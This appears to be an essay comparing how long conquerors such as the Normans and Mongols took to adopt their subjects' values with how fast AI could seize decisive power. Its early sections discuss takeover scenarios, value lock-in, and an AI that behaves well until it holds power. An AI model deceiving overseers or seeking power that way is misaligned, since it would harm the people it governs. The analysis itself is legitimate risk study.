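# How long conquerors took to be absorbed, compared with how fast AI could take over

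## The comparison between absorption and takeover

Absorption occurs when a ruling group takes on the language, identity and values of the people it conquered. Historians have traced it in England after the Norman Conquest, in China under a series of rulers from the northern steppe, and in Persia under Turks and Mongols. It usually took generations, and in some cases it never finished. The Normans invaded England in 1066, and three centuries later the country's rulers still used French in law and government. Kublai Khan proclaimed the Mongol Yuan dynasty in China in 1271, and its ruling class was still recognisably Mongol when the dynasty fell in 1368.

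Researchers who study the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) consider much shorter periods. In some of their scenarios, AI systems go from roughly human ability to control of human affairs in a few years or months. The difference matters to anyone who hopes that a powerful AI with its own aims would adopt human values by living among humans, as some conquerors adopted the ways of their subjects. No published work appears to make the whole comparison. Historians have debated whether and how conquerors changed, and writers on AI have debated, mostly separately, how fast a takeover could happen and how much AI inherits from human culture.

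### The thesis that civilisations absorb their conquerors

In 1853 Karl Marx wrote of an "eternal law of history" by which the superior civilisation of the subjects conquers its barbarian conquerors. He claimed that the Arabs, Turks, Tartars and Mughals who had overrun India soon became Hindu in their ways. This is weak history, since the Mughal emperors were still Muslims when he wrote. Marx made an exception for the British. He thought they were the first conquerors more advanced than the Indians, and that Indian civilisation therefore could not absorb them.

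The French historian René Grousset gave a much fuller statement in *L'empire des steppes* (1938), a history of Central Asia translated into English as *The Empire of the Steppes*. He wrote that for thirteen centuries mounted archers from the grasslands had a military advantage over farming states, and from time to time they took the throne of China or Persia. He called these invasions one of the geographical laws of history and described an opposite law, by which the old civilised countries slowly absorb the invaders. The horsemen form a thin aristocracy scattered through a dense population and disappear into it, while also coming to live and govern by the customs of the civilisation they defeated. Grousset wrote that fifty years after the conquest, everything often goes on as if it had never happened.

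He also gave a timetable in generations. A nomad chief allies himself with one Chinese faction against another and settles his people on the frontier as defenders of the empire. One or two generations later, his grandsons know enough Chinese culture to seize the throne, and they do. After another two or three generations, unless a Chinese revolt has already driven them out, they have lost the toughness of steppe life and the next horde conquers them. At 25 years to a generation, full absorption comes 50 to 75 years after they take the throne, which roughly agrees with his fifty-year remark.

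Grousset argues that the absorbed conquerors' values changed as well as their manners, because they fought for their subjects' civilisation. The Tuoba, a steppe people who ruled northern China in the fifth century, defended it against other nomads. Kublai pursued the ambition of earlier Chinese dynasties to dominate Asia. But these are the aims of an imperial court, and a ruler can adopt them without caring much about the farmers who pay for them.

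Specialists have since attacked the Chinese version of the thesis, known as sinicisation, which holds that China's neighbours and conquerors simply turned Chinese because the culture attracted them. In *Sinicisation, the Tribute System and Dynasties*, Millward (2023) treats this as a myth that helps the present Chinese government describe a history of conquest as peaceful growth. Grousset saw the Inner Asian conquests of the Qing, the Manchu dynasty that ruled China from 1644 to 1912, as the old programme of Chinese imperialism, which foreign rulers carried out on China's behalf. Millward instead attributes them to the dynasty's struggle of more than a century with the Zunghars, a confederation of western Mongols. If historians can interpret the same wars in both ways, a ruler's conduct is uncertain evidence of whose values he holds.

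Historians still disagree about the sinicisation thesis. In 1996 Evelyn Rawski reported that newer scholarship rejected it and stressed the empire's links with the non-Chinese peoples of Inner Asia. Ho (1998) defended the older view against her. They disagree partly because the word has several uses. Cheng (2021), in *The Evolution of “Sinicisation”*, found that scholars had used it since the early twentieth century in three distinct kinds of historical argument. The record outside China is mixed. Saunders, in *The Nomad as Empire Builder*, put the Magyars and the Ottoman Turks among the nomads who took up settled civilisation, and the Scythians and Cumans among those who stayed illiterate herders to the end.

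Absorption is therefore not a law, but the criticism leaves room for the weaker claim that many conquerors changed a good deal over several generations. The criticism affects the comparison with AI in only one direction. If conquerors kept more of their identity than Grousset believed, absorption is slower or less complete than he thought.

### Why anyone would expect it of AI

Today's language models learn from an enormous amount of human writing before anyone uses them. Unlike steppe horsemen, who met Chinese culture as outsiders, a language model has no earlier culture and starts with human languages, stories and moral arguments. On this view, much of the absorption has happened before any conquest could begin.

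The economist Robin Hanson made a broader case of this kind in *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children* (Quillette, 2023). He defines a person's "genes" as whatever shapes the behaviour of that person and their descendants, and argues that most human genes in this sense have been cultural for at least ten thousand years. On this view, AI systems that take over human culture count as descendants, and fighting them because they are strange is an evolutionary mistake. Someone can accept Hanson's definition and still reject his conclusion, because what natural selection favours does not settle what people have reason to want.

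Lantz's *Tales from the Drift Wars* paraphrases a debate that shows Hanson's view of values more directly. In it, "Robin" expects AI to inherit many human values because systems that act as if they share them make the best products, and he compares this to how societies raise children. His opponent, "Katja", replies that biology may limit which values humans can have, whereas an AI could have any. The commercial argument is also incomplete, because customers reward the behaviour they can see, and an AI could behave well in its job for reasons that would no longer apply once it had power.

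Outsiders who know their hosts' culture well can still take power, and that familiarity can make a takeover easier. The essay *al-Mamluk Takeover* compares AI systems with the Mamluks, slave soldiers whom the sultans of medieval Egypt bought young and trained for skill and loyalty. Their land grants returned to the state when they died, so they could not build up family power. Mamluks nevertheless killed the sultan's heir in 1250, and they went on to rule Egypt until 1517. In Grousset's account of the frontier chiefs, the grandsons' Chinese learning likewise helped equip them to take the throne.

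Two parts of the historical explanation also apply poorly to AI. The demographic part of Grousset's process depends on the conquerors being few and marrying into the population, but software can copy itself and cannot intermarry. Marx thought the British were an exception because a civilisation absorbs only conquerors less advanced than itself. If he was right, an AI more capable than humans would be an exception too.

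AI could even change human culture instead of being absorbed into it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), a paper on how humans might lose control by small steps, describes a culture that is produced mostly by AI systems and changes too fast for people to understand or take part in. Humans and AI might then come to agree because the humans had changed. This would not be absorption in the sense that matters here, which requires the rulers to become more like the people they rule.

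### The argument in premises

In the study of AI risk, decisive power is enough power that no remaining actor or coalition can stop or reverse what its holder does. A takeover happens when AI systems gain decisive power against human wishes, whether suddenly or gradually. Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. A takeover may happen during takeoff, after it or never, because ability and power are different. *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* argues that an AI that weighs its options would try to take over only if it saw a realistic chance of success, which depends on its surroundings as well as its skill.

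The pessimistic argument then runs as follows.

1. The absorption of a ruling group takes a time A.
2. AI systems could gain decisive power in a time P.
3. If A is much longer than P, absorption cannot prevent harm from a takeover.
4. A is much longer than P.
5. Therefore absorption cannot prevent harm from a takeover.

The second premise has loose historical precedents. Kokotajlo (2020), in *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover*, pointed out that small European expeditions conquered huge regions within a few years. He added that he was not a historian and that the cases prove nothing about AI. They are also poor examples of absorption, because Mexico and Peru adopted Spanish and Catholicism far more than the Spaniards adopted local languages and religions.

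Because convergence is gradual, A is better described by a half-life, the time in which half of an initial difference between two groups disappears, than by a single date. If the half-life h is constant, the share of the difference left after a time t is 2^(−t/h). If Grousset's "as if it had never happened" means that nine-tenths of the difference has gone after fifty years, the half-life is about 15 years. In that case 91 per cent of the difference remains after two years and 40 per cent after twenty. With a half-life of fifty years, the figures are 97 and 76 per cent. These numbers are only illustrations, but they show that even in Grousset's quick version of absorption, very little of the difference would disappear during a two-year takeover, though a fair amount would during one that takes two decades.

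Revolt or a new invasion also ended many conquests before the conquerors were absorbed. These cases give only a minimum time for absorption. The Yuan lasted 97 years, but we can't tell from that how long the Mongols in China would have taken to be absorbed.

### Convergence before power or after it

The third premise is open to two readings, and the argument is much stronger on one of them.

On the stricter reading, AI systems must come to share human values before their power is decisive, because afterwards nobody can correct them. A and P are then the right quantities to compare, and the main uncertainty is when to start measuring. If we start when an AI first acts in the world with some independence, a short P leaves almost no time. If we start with training, the AI may already have partly converged on human values by then, and the pace of a human conquest is a poor guide to how long the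 rest would take.

On the looser reading, convergence can come after the takeover, as it usually did in history. The Normans held England long before they thought of themselves as English, and Grousset's fifty years begin with the conquest. P therefore hardly matters. The relevant comparison is between A and how long the conquered survive with enough of their culture, and enough contact with their rulers, to influence them. The rulers' values must also stay open to change. Writers on AI call it lock-in when the values in control can no longer be changed from outside. If lock-in came early, surviving for a long time would not help the conquered influence their rulers.

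Human conquerors had practical reasons to keep their subjects alive. In Grousset's account, the nomad saw the farmer as a tenant from whom he could extract tribute every year. Even so, Grousset reports that Genghis Khan wanted to turn the millet fields around Beijing into pasture after conquering the region. An AI that could run farms, factories and power stations without people would not have the nomad's need for tribute as a reason to spare them. Its speed of thought would also make it unclear whether to measure the interval in calendar time or in subjective time, meaning the amount of thinking done. A mind running 100 times faster than a human one has 100 subjective years in one calendar year.

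Convergence after a takeover cannot help the people killed during it. Grousset covers the killing at the start of nomad rule with only a phrase about its first hours. Absorption came too late for those victims, whatever it later did for the survivors' grandchildren.

### Four things that can converge

"The conquerors were absorbed" can mean that they changed their language, identity, social position or values. Each of these can change at a different pace.

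Language is the easiest part of absorption to observe, and it can change long before identity and social position do. In the twelfth century the Jurchen, a people from Manchuria, ruled northern China, and their emperor Shizong complained that his Jurchen soldiers spoke only Chinese, though they were still the army of a conquering class. Identity is the group people think they belong to, and they can keep it for generations after losing its language. Social position concerns whether law, privilege and marriage still set the rulers apart as a separate group. Most Manchus in China spoke Chinese by the nineteenth century, yet they remained members of a hereditary military order, with state stipends, almost until the dynasty fell in 1912.

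The safety of the ruled depends on value convergence, the part of absorption that concerns what people want and think is right. A lord who speaks his tenants' language may still take their land. The gap between sharing a language and sharing values is widest with AI, because a language model is fluent from the start, and its fluency is no evidence of what it would do with decisive power.

Values are also the hardest of the four to date. Medieval clerks recorded names, marriages, laws and the language of the courts, but seldom what barons thought they owed to peasants. Most historical estimates of A therefore measure language, identity or social position, and may overstate or understate how long values took to converge. A ruler can, for example, adopt his subjects' religion within a few years but keep his own language for life.

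## How long the Normans took to become English

*The Missing Link in English Etymology* (Rothwell, 1991) reports that the literate classes of England spoke and wrote French for some three centuries after 1066. By the test of language, then, the Normans took three hundred years to become English. But in the late 1170s, little more than a century after the conquest, a royal official wrote that one could hardly tell free people of English descent from free people of Norman descent. Both statements are probably right, but they concern different things, language and descent, so the answers they give differ by nearly two hundred years.

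### A new ruling class

Duke William of Normandy won the Battle of Hastings in October 1066 and took the English crown at Christmas. English revolts continued until about 1071. William put them down with great violence and gave the defeated lords' land to followers from Normandy and elsewhere in northern France. In 1086 his officials surveyed the kingdom for Domesday Book, which lists who held each estate and who had held it before the conquest. By then only a handful of Englishmen remained among the great landholders. Gillingham (2005), in *Problems of Integration within the Lands Ruled by the Norman and Angevin Kings of England*, calls this dispossession of the old elite unparalleled in European history.

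English churchmen were also kept out of high office. Eadmer, an English monk at Canterbury, complained around 1120 that no amount of virtue could win an Englishman promotion. In 1125, almost sixty years after Hastings, the historian William of Malmesbury wrote that no Englishman was an earl, a bishop or an abbot, and he saw no hope of change.

### When the settlers' descendants became English

In 1100 William the Conqueror's son Henry I married Matilda, who descended from the old English kings through her mother. People at the time mocked the royal couple as Godric and Godgiva, two typically English names. A generation later, some people who still spoke French were ready to treat the English past as their own. In the late 1130s Geoffrey Gaimar wrote a history of the English in French verse, the earliest history in that language. Gillingham points out that Gaimar could criticise William in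 it and present Hereward, a leader of the English resistance, as a hero.

Greenwald (2017), in *The Battle of the Standard (1138)*, judges how far the two peoples had merged by examining a battle at Northallerton in Yorkshire, where local barons of continental descent fought alongside Flemish mercenaries and levies from English parishes against King David of Scotland. Greenwald argues that these barons were bilingual and had taken on an English identity, though they were still proud of their Norman ancestry. Within fifteen years, however, the chroniclers Henry of Huntingdon and Aelred of Rievaulx had described the barons as Normans and praised them as a superior people. In the 1160s, by contrast, Aelred called King Henry II the cornerstone that joined an English wall to a Norman one, and said that England now had bishops and abbots of English stock and knights of mixed descent. Aelred was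 praising a king, so some of this may be flattery. His two accounts also show how much a writer's purpose could affect which identity he gave to the same class of people. The battle is therefore better evidence that people could hold both identities 72 years after the conquest than that the Normans had become fully English by then.

The most useful single piece of evidence is a handbook on the king's finances by Henry II's treasurer, Richard FitzNigel. He wrote it as a conversation between a master and a pupil, set in the year beginning December 1176. In Fordham's English translation, *The Dialogue concerning the Exchequer*, the master explains the murder fine. After the conquest, the English ambushed Normans in woods and remote places. The kings tried torture, and when that failed they fined the whole district if someone had secretly killed a Norman there and nobody could find the killer.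 The fine could reach 44 pounds of silver. The district originally paid nothing if the victim was English. But the master says the two peoples had since lived together and intermarried until one could hardly tell who was English and who was Norman. Officials therefore imposed the fine for almost any unsolved secret killing.

FitzNigel's account is better evidence than a chronicler's praise, because officials had to decide in real cases whether a dead man counted as Norman. But they also had a motive to give up the distinction, since doing so brought the treasury money from more deaths. FitzNigel also made an exception for villeins, the unfree peasants who could not leave their condition without their lord's consent. Villeins were a large part of the population, and officials could still recognise them. He therefore describes a merger between the conquerors and only the free English.

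In *The English and the Normans*, the fullest modern study, Thomas (2003) finds that hostility lasted well into the twelfth century, but that the two peoples then merged "quite quickly", and by about 1200 the aristocracy firmly considered itself English. Klaus Hillingmeier, in a German study mentioned by Gillingham, argued for a later date, with a popular English consciousness clearly emerging only in the middle of the thirteenth century. The date for the aristocracy may not apply to the rest of the population.

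The royal family held the most power, and it was slower to become English than the barons below it. The Waltham Chronicle, written by a man who thought of himself as English, still referred to "our Norman kings" in the 1180s, and Gerald of Wales described the dynasty as Norman until about 1217. As far as Gillingham can tell, the kings also saw themselves as Norman. This matters for the comparison with AI because the safety of the ruled depends most on whoever holds decisive power.

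Grousset estimated that steppe conquerors were absorbed in 50 to 75 years. The Norman barons took about twice as long to become English, even though they started much closer to their subjects in religion and law than any nomad was to a Chinese farmer. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because Grousset was thinking more of manners and toughness than of what people called themselves. Still, the English case gives no reason to think absorption was faster than he estimated.

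### What set the pace

Marriage with the English contributed much to the Normans becoming English, though nobody can say exactly how much. Van Houts (2012), in *Intermarriage*, reports that there are no statistics on these marriages and that historians have relied heavily on names. English families began giving their sons continental names very soon after the conquest, while English names for women lasted longer. The historian Cecily Clark attributed this difference to marriages between foreign men and English women. If she was right, many children of the second generation had an English mother and grew up among English speakers.

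Growing up in England did affect the language settlers spoke. The chronicler Orderic Vitalis believed that William I tried to learn English to judge cases without an interpreter, but gave up because he was too old and too busy. According to Gillingham, the next generation of settlers learned it quite quickly, while ambitious English people learned French.

The settlers also had practical reasons to care about the English past. William claimed to be the lawful heir of Edward the Confessor, the last king of the old royal line, so he preserved the kingdom and its law. His followers held their new estates on the same terms as their English predecessors, and a baron defending his rights had to appeal to English custom. Thomas adds that the royal government kept the idea of England alive by continuing to act in England's name.

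But many of the greatest families had good reason to remain Norman, because they held land in both England and Normandy. In 1204 King Philip II of France conquered Normandy, and most of these families had to choose one king and lose the land they held under the other. This happened about 27 years after FitzNigel's remark, so it cannot have started the merger, but it removed a reason for the greatest families to remain Norman.

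During the twelfth century people in England came to regard the Welsh, Scots and Irish as primitive. Some scholars think this shared contempt completed the union of Normans and English, but Greenwald rejects that explanation. Accounts of the Battle of the Standard give him some support, because the chroniclers praised the barons as Normans even though the enemy was Scottish.

None of this made the outcome certain, and Thomas criticises earlier historians for complacently assuming that the Normans were bound to become English. One comparison within England strongly supports him. After the conquest William brought Jews from Rouen to London. They spoke French, as the barons did, and by the 1220s they had communities in about twenty towns. But religion ruled out intermarriage, and in 1222 a Church council had a deacon burnt because he had converted to Judaism for love of a Jewish woman. Mobs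 killed Jews in several towns in 1190, and in 1290 Edward I expelled those who remained. They had lived in England for about two hundred years without being absorbed, while the barons became English. Marriage and a common religion explain this difference much better than length of residence, which was similar for both groups.

### When French stopped being a mother tongue

Rothwell (1976), in *The Role of French in Thirteenth-Century England*, argues for an early date. The settlers' descendants could have kept French as a native language only by marrying among themselves, he says, and they did not. In his view, hardly anyone in England outside the king's immediate circle was a native speaker of French by 1200. He cites Gerald of Wales, who scolded a lazy nephew in about 1208 for learning neither Latin nor French. Gerald praised another young man, John Blund, who had learned excellent French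 from uncles with long experience of France. Both remarks imply that a well-connected boy had to study the language.

Rothwell's other main source is a rhyming French primer that Walter of Bibbesworth wrote in about 1250 for a noblewoman, Dyonise de Mountechensi. She wanted to teach her children the French they would need to manage their estates. Bibbesworth arranged the vocabulary by subject, from parts of the body to baking and brewing, and put English translations above the harder words. Rothwell infers that Dyonise's native language was English.

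The linguists Sarah Thomason and Terrence Kaufman put the change a little later. They argued in 1988 that the nobility switched to English between 1200 and 1250, after the loss of Normandy had turned them against French. Timofeeva and Ingham (2018), in *Special issue on mechanisms of French contact influence in Middle English*, call this social explanation essentially speculative and find its dates implausible. French words entered English in large numbers from the middle of the thirteenth century, just when people who knew French were supposedly disappearing.

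Ingham (2009), in *Middle English and Anglo-Norman in Contact*, had already objected in detail to the early dates. He points out that Bibbesworth taught vocabulary, not grammar, and Bibbesworth himself says he need not go over the French everyone can speak. A mother who wanted the French words for farm tools may have spoken the language well. Ingham also maintains that nobody in England wrote a textbook of French grammar before the early fifteenth century. That claim is too strong if Rothwell is right to date a short Latin treatise on French verbs to the early thirteenth century.

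Ingham's better evidence comes from grammar. If the French of England had been a badly learned school subject, its writers should have made learners' mistakes. Medieval English used one past tense for both single events and continuing states, whereas French had two, which English speakers could easily have confused. Ingham collected 250 passages about the past that contained words such as "then", which usually point to a single event. The writers used the expected tense in 240 of them, and the clear oddities all involved one construction with the verb "to be". They also kept up with changes in continental French grammar around 1300, and generally got the gender of nouns right until late in the fourteenth century. But the people who wrote these texts were the ones who used French most, so their grammar is little guide to the French of a country knight who never wrote anything.

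The two sides are closer than they sound. Ingham argues for stable bilingualism in *The diffusion of higher-status lexis in medieval England* (2018), but accepts that few people in England, if any, spoke only French by about 1300. Boys still learned Latin through French in the grammar schools of the 1330s. *Differing forms of contact influence between Middle English and Anglo-Norman*, also by Ingham, describes French as a second language that children picked up at church schools until about 1350, when they were young enough to become fluent. Rothwell later wrote that the literate classes often used French alongside their native English. The two disagree mainly about how fluent educated people were in French after 1250, and the grammatical evidence better supports Ingham's view. But fluent French at that date doesn't show that its speakers still felt Norman, since most of them also spoke English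 and many had no Norman ancestors.

French survived longest in government and law. In 1362 Parliament ordered lawyers to plead in English. The statute, which was itself written in French and appears in *Alexander's British statutes in force in Maryland* (1912), describes French as "much unknown in the said Realm" and complains that people in court could not understand what their own pleaders said for or against them. Lawyers continued to use French after the statute. Ingham quotes the lawyer William Paston arguing a point in French in 1422 and writing a letter in English about eight years later. Parliament did not require English alone for court proceedings and records until the *Proceedings in Courts of Justice Act* of 1731. By then the lawyers' French was a professional jargon, but it still kept their clients from following arguments over their own land, much as the language of a foreign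 ruling class would have.

In September 1399 Henry of Lancaster claimed the throne from Richard II in English. His speech began "I, Henry of Lancaster challenge this realm of England and the crown," in the modernised spelling of murreyandblue's *Necessitas non habet leger* (2015). He became Henry IV, and popular accounts such as iiab.live's *Henry IV of England* call him the first ruler since the conquest whose mother tongue was English. That is difficult to establish for any medieval prince, since clerks had little reason to record which language a royal child's nurse spoke to him. The speech is firmer evidence, because it shows that by 1399 a claimant to the throne thought English was the right language for making his claim.

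### What happened to values

The clearest moral change after the conquest counts against the thesis that conquerors adopt the values of the conquered. Slavery was legal in England in 1066. William of Malmesbury believed that William I abolished the slave trade at the urging of Lanfranc, his Italian archbishop of Canterbury. In the early twelfth century the poet Lawrence of Durham wrote that in this respect foreigners treated the English better than the English had treated themselves. Gillingham thinks a Christian argument probably had some effect, though he notes that historians have suggested other reasons. If this account is right, within about twenty years the conquered came to share a value that the conquerors had brought with them.

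The English also became more like their rulers in manners. William of Malmesbury regarded 1066 as a political catastrophe for the English but a cultural benefit, because he thought French habits had made them less barbarous. He traced this French influence back five hundred years, to a king of Kent who had married a Frankish princess. The rulers also adopted English law and worshipped English saints, so the society that called itself English in 1200 was a mixture.

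Medieval writers give only a few glimpses of how the new rulers treated ordinary people. The Anglo-Saxon Chronicle's entry for 1087 contains a bitter remark that unlawful acts increased as talk of just law increased. FitzNigel tells a more hopeful story about Henry I. Peasants on the royal estates had to carry food long distances to the court, and crowds of them came to the king and held out their ploughs to show that farming was suffering. Henry consulted his nobles and had his officials replace the food with money payments. The peasants' distress may have moved him, but FitzNigel also says that he needed ready cash for his wars across the Channel.

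The English evidence therefore cannot show when Norman and English values converged. The two peoples also already shared a religion, and their laws had a good deal in common, so they had fewer differences to overcome. The time they took is a poor guide to how long rulers with very different values would need.

In the table below, "about" marks a date that historians can only estimate.

| Measure | What it tracks | Date | Years since 1066 |
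|---|---|---|---|
| William I ends the slave trade, if William of Malmesbury is right | Values, with the English adopting a Norman policy | by 1087 | at most 21 |
| The settlers' children learn English | Language | about 1090–1100 | about 25–35 |
| Barons at the Battle of the Standard are both English and Norman | Identity | 1138 | 72 |
| Aelred describes bishops of English stock and knights of mixed descent | Social position | 1160s | about 100 |
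| FitzNigel can hardly tell free English and Normans apart | Identity and social position | about 1177 | about 111 |
| The aristocracy is firmly English, according to Thomas | Identity | about 1200 | about 135 |
| French is no longer a mother tongue outside the king's circle, according to Rothwell | Language | about 1200 | about 135 |
| The king loses Normandy | Political ties | 1204 | 138 |
| Gerald of Wales still calls the kings Norman | Identity of the dynasty | about 1217 | about 150 |
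| Bibbesworth writes his French primer | Language | about 1250 | about 185 |
| Few people, if any, speak only French, according to Ingham | Language | about 1300 | about 235 |
| Parliament orders pleading in English | Language of the courts | 1362 | 296 |
| Henry IV claims the throne in English | Language of the monarchy | 1399 | 333 |
| Parliament ends the use of French in court proceedings | Language of the courts | 1731 | 665 |

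## The Mongols in China, Persia and the western steppe

The Mongols differed far more from their subjects than the Normans did, and they ruled several very different societies at almost the same time. By the 1270s descendants of Genghis Khan governed China, Persia, Central Asia and the steppe north of the Black Sea. These rulers had inherited the same army and religion, so if some of them changed faster than others, the causes probably lie mostly in what they met after the conquest. The German historian Herbert Franke (1966) thought that local civilisations had assimilated the Mongols everywhere, though "in varying degrees".

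### How long the Mongols ruled China

Genghis Khan's army captured Beijing from the Jurchen in 1215, and the Mongols destroyed the Jurchen state in 1234. Genghis's grandson Kublai became Great Khan in 1260 and gave his dynasty its Chinese name, Yuan, in 1271. In 1276 Kublai's troops took Hangzhou, the capital of the Song dynasty, which still ruled the south. The armies of a new Chinese dynasty, the Ming, drove the Mongol court back to the steppe in 1368. By then Beijing had been under Mongol rule for 153 years and Hangzhou for 92.

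Even the shorter period is longer than the 50 to 75 years that Grousset allowed for absorption. The slow conquest also gave the Mongols an unusual chance to learn. Franke (1978), in *From Tribal Chieftain to Universal Emperor and God*, points out that no other conqueror in medieval China had taken three generations to win the whole country, but he judges that the court's absorption into Chinese civilisation was "gradual but never fully effected".

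### Rites that the emperors avoided

Franke's best evidence is religious ritual. Chinese officials expected an emperor to sacrifice in person to Heaven and to his own ancestors, because these acts showed that he ruled by right. Kublai ordered an ancestral temple in 1263, but he sent two princes and two Chinese officials to make the first offering. No Mongol emperor performed the ancestral sacrifice himself in the Chinese manner until 1309, which was 94 years after the fall of Beijing. Ministers urged Kublai's successor to attend the sacrifice to Heaven, but he refused. Tugh Temür was apparently the first Mongol emperor to attend, in 1330. He had come to power through a coup, and Franke suspects that he wanted all the legitimacy he could get.

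The emperors meanwhile kept up Mongol rites, which they treated largely as a family matter and closed to Chinese officials. Towards the end of each year shamans tied up the emperor, his wife and the princes with ropes of black and white wool. They recited spells, surrounded the emperor with smoke and cut the ropes. He then spat three times and gave the shamans his cap and robes to get rid of the old year's bad luck. Franke suggests that the Chinese ancestral rite probably seemed lifeless to the Mongols by comparison, because they were used to honouring lifelike portraits of the dead rather than tablets with names on them.

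Attendance at a ceremony is weak evidence of a ruler's values, and Tugh Temür may have believed no more than his predecessors did. The earlier emperors' long refusal to attend is better evidence, because attending would have required little of them and would have pleased the officials they relied on. Their reluctance suggests that they did not think of themselves as Chinese rulers.

### What the advisers wanted

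Chinese advisers, not the emperors, proposed most of the changes. Liu Bingzhong, a scholar and former monk, suggested the name Yuan ("origin"), from the *Book of Changes*, and planned Kublai's two capitals on Chinese models. In 1313 the court restored the civil service examinations and made official the philosopher Zhu Xi's interpretation of the Confucian classics. Franke describes a constant struggle, sometimes open and sometimes hidden, between advisers of different persuasions. He thinks the emperors were mostly passive and allowed such changes more than they wanted them.

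The official history of the Yuan dynasty makes the Mongol court look more Chinese than it was. The Chinese scholars who compiled it stressed whatever looked Chinese and tended to leave out Mongol religion and Tibetan Buddhism.

Franke offers one piece of evidence about values. The early khans claimed that Heaven had given them the whole world, and by peace they meant everyone's submission to them. Their word for the throne meant "the seat of joy", because ruling over others was a pleasure. Duties towards the people became more prominent in official statements only under Kublai, some 45 years after the capture of Beijing, and Franke has no doubt this was due to Chinese influence. But Chinese scholars drafted Kublai's early edicts and filled them with allusions to the classics. The edicts show that he let his officials speak this way, but they don't show that he agreed with them.

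A story about Genghis Khan illustrates the difficulty. In 1224, when he was thinking of invading India, his men met a green animal with one horn, and it spoke. His adviser Yelü Chucai, who had a Chinese education, told him that Heaven had sent it and wanted him to spare lives, and Genghis turned back. The story comes from Yelü's funeral inscription, whose writer had reason to flatter Yelü. The historian Igor de Rachewiltz thinks that the Mongols may really have seen an unfamiliar animal, possibly a rhinoceros, and that Yelü made use of it. If so, Yelü saved many lives by appealing to a god Genghis already believed in, without getting him to adopt any Chinese value.

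Tibetan Buddhism gave the emperors an alternative to becoming Chinese. Tibetan lamas taught that Kublai and his heirs were universal Buddhist rulers, whose authority did not depend on Confucian approval. After 1368 the khans in Mongolia relied more on this idea than on their claim to the Chinese throne. Franke writes that in China the same man was chief of his clan and tribes, Great Khan, Chinese emperor and Buddhist universal emperor, and compares these roles to clothes that he could change to suit the occasion. Such a ruler could know a good deal about Chinese culture without feeling bound by it.

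### Whether the emperors could read Chinese

Herbert Franke had earlier written an article on this question, *Could the Mongol Emperors read and write Chinese?* (1953). The question matters because an emperor who could not read Chinese depended on translators and advisers for everything he knew of Confucian thought.

Some high-ranking Mongols certainly could not read Chinese, the language of most of their subjects. In 1294 a poor widow offered to sell a jade seal to Kököjü, a member of the censorate, which monitored the conduct of officials. Kököjü could not read Chinese, but other people soon identified the seal as the lost seal of China's first emperor. The Mongols had by then held Beijing for 79 years, and Kököjü's grandfather had been one of Genghis Khan's generals.

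Translators also brought Chinese books to Mongol readers. According to Franke's 1966 study, at least seven works besides Buddhist scriptures appeared in print in Mongolian, and translators finished manuscripts of nine more. This suggests that educated Mongols were interested in Chinese ideas and that many needed translations to read about them. Later emperors were better educated in Chinese. Tugh Temür practised calligraphy, and Franke associates his coup with a turn towards Chinese culture, but by then the dynasty had only about forty years left in China.

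### Absorption after 1368

Many Mongols stayed in China when their emperor fled. Most had been born there and had never seen Mongolia. Others came south later to escape poverty and war on the steppe, and tens of thousands had joined the Ming by 1449. In *Aliens and Emperors*, Guida (2018) argues that these Mongols became Chinese more under the Ming than under the Yuan. She examines the lives of nine Mongol officials in the *Ming History*, the official account of the dynasty. One had a Mongol name meaning "ugly donkey", and the emperor renamed him Li Xian, from a word for "wise". Another, Batu Temür, became Wu Yuncheng because too many Mongols shared his old name. His sons and grandsons fought for the Ming as well.

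The *Ming History* includes such men as models of foreigners whom Chinese civilisation had transformed, so these biographies can't tell us how typical they were. But in 1376 an official called Zeng Bingzheng complained to the first Ming emperor that many Mongols and other foreigners had taken Chinese surnames and now looked no different from Chinese people. Some held high office and others were rich merchants. FitzNigel made much the same remark about the free Normans and English, but he was content with what he saw, while Zeng feared that the new names hid old loyalties. Zeng quoted an old saying that people of another kind must have a different mind, and he wanted the emperor to make these people take back their former names so that officials could recognise them.

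The emperor had already, in 1370, forbidden Mongols to change their names because he wanted foreigners to remain recognisable, though he went on giving Chinese names to those who had served him well. In 1372 he issued a marriage rule, later Article 122 of the Ming law code, that seems to have had the opposite purpose of making foreigners' grandchildren Chinese. Mongols and *semu*, the mostly western and Central Asian peoples who had served under the Yuan, had to marry Chinese partners and could not marry among themselves. The penalty was eighty strokes with a heavy stick, followed by enslavement to the state. The law made an exception for some Muslims and for Kipchaks, a Turkic people, in case no Chinese person wanted to marry them.

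*The Mandate of Heaven and The Great Ming Code*, a study of early Ming law, gathers the reasons Ming jurists gave for the rule. Some wanted to stop the Mongols from growing in number. Others hoped that Mongols who lived in Chinese families would learn Chinese morals, and feared that Mongols who married each other would pass their customs on to their neighbours. None explained how officials were to enforce the rule. It also required both partners to consent, so a Mongol whom no Chinese person would marry could not legally marry anyone.

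Historians disagree about what the rule meant and how much it achieved. Henry Serruys, who wrote the main studies of Mongols in Ming China, thought it only forbade marriage between people whose families an earlier marriage had already connected. Wolfgang Franke, in *Zur Frage der Mongolen in China nach dem Sturz der Yüan-Dynastie*, rejects this reading because the exception for Muslims and Kipchaks would then make no sense, since they could already have married unrelated people from their own group. He also discusses a later Chinese text, by an unknown author, that describes the "beggar households" near the city of Changshu as descendants of Mongols who had at first married among themselves. Franke thinks nobody can yet prove or disprove this, but if it is true, some Mongols ignored the law.

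A Muslim community still existed in the port of Quanzhou in the late Ming, some two centuries after the marriage law, and *Changing Identities* (Li, 2017) examines how its families arranged their marriages. Herbert Franke was therefore too confident in 1966 when he credited the law with the virtual extinction of foreign groups in China within a fairly short time, and wrote that Chinese civilisation had won a complete victory by the end of the fourteenth century. The law did put pressure on Mongols, but the wish for safety and a career may have influenced them as much. Zeng's complaint shows that many had changed their names within eight years of the dynasty's fall.

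The Mongols also influenced the Chinese. Under the Yuan, some Chinese pretended to be Mongols to gain privileges. The Ming adopted the Mongol system of hereditary military households. *Mongol Impact on China* (Rossabi, 2020) reports the historian David Robinson's finding that Ming emperors displayed their skill at riding and archery, as the khans had.

Much of the absorption in China therefore happened after the Mongols had lost power there. Those who went back to Mongolia kept their own language and state, and for a long time their khans regarded themselves as the lawful rulers of China. The Mongols who became Chinese had to live under a Chinese emperor. Some had no doubt grown close to Chinese ways before 1368, and may have stayed for that reason. Even so, this case gives little support to the idea that subjects change their rulers' ways, because by then the former subjects had the army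 and made the laws.

### Persia and the western steppe

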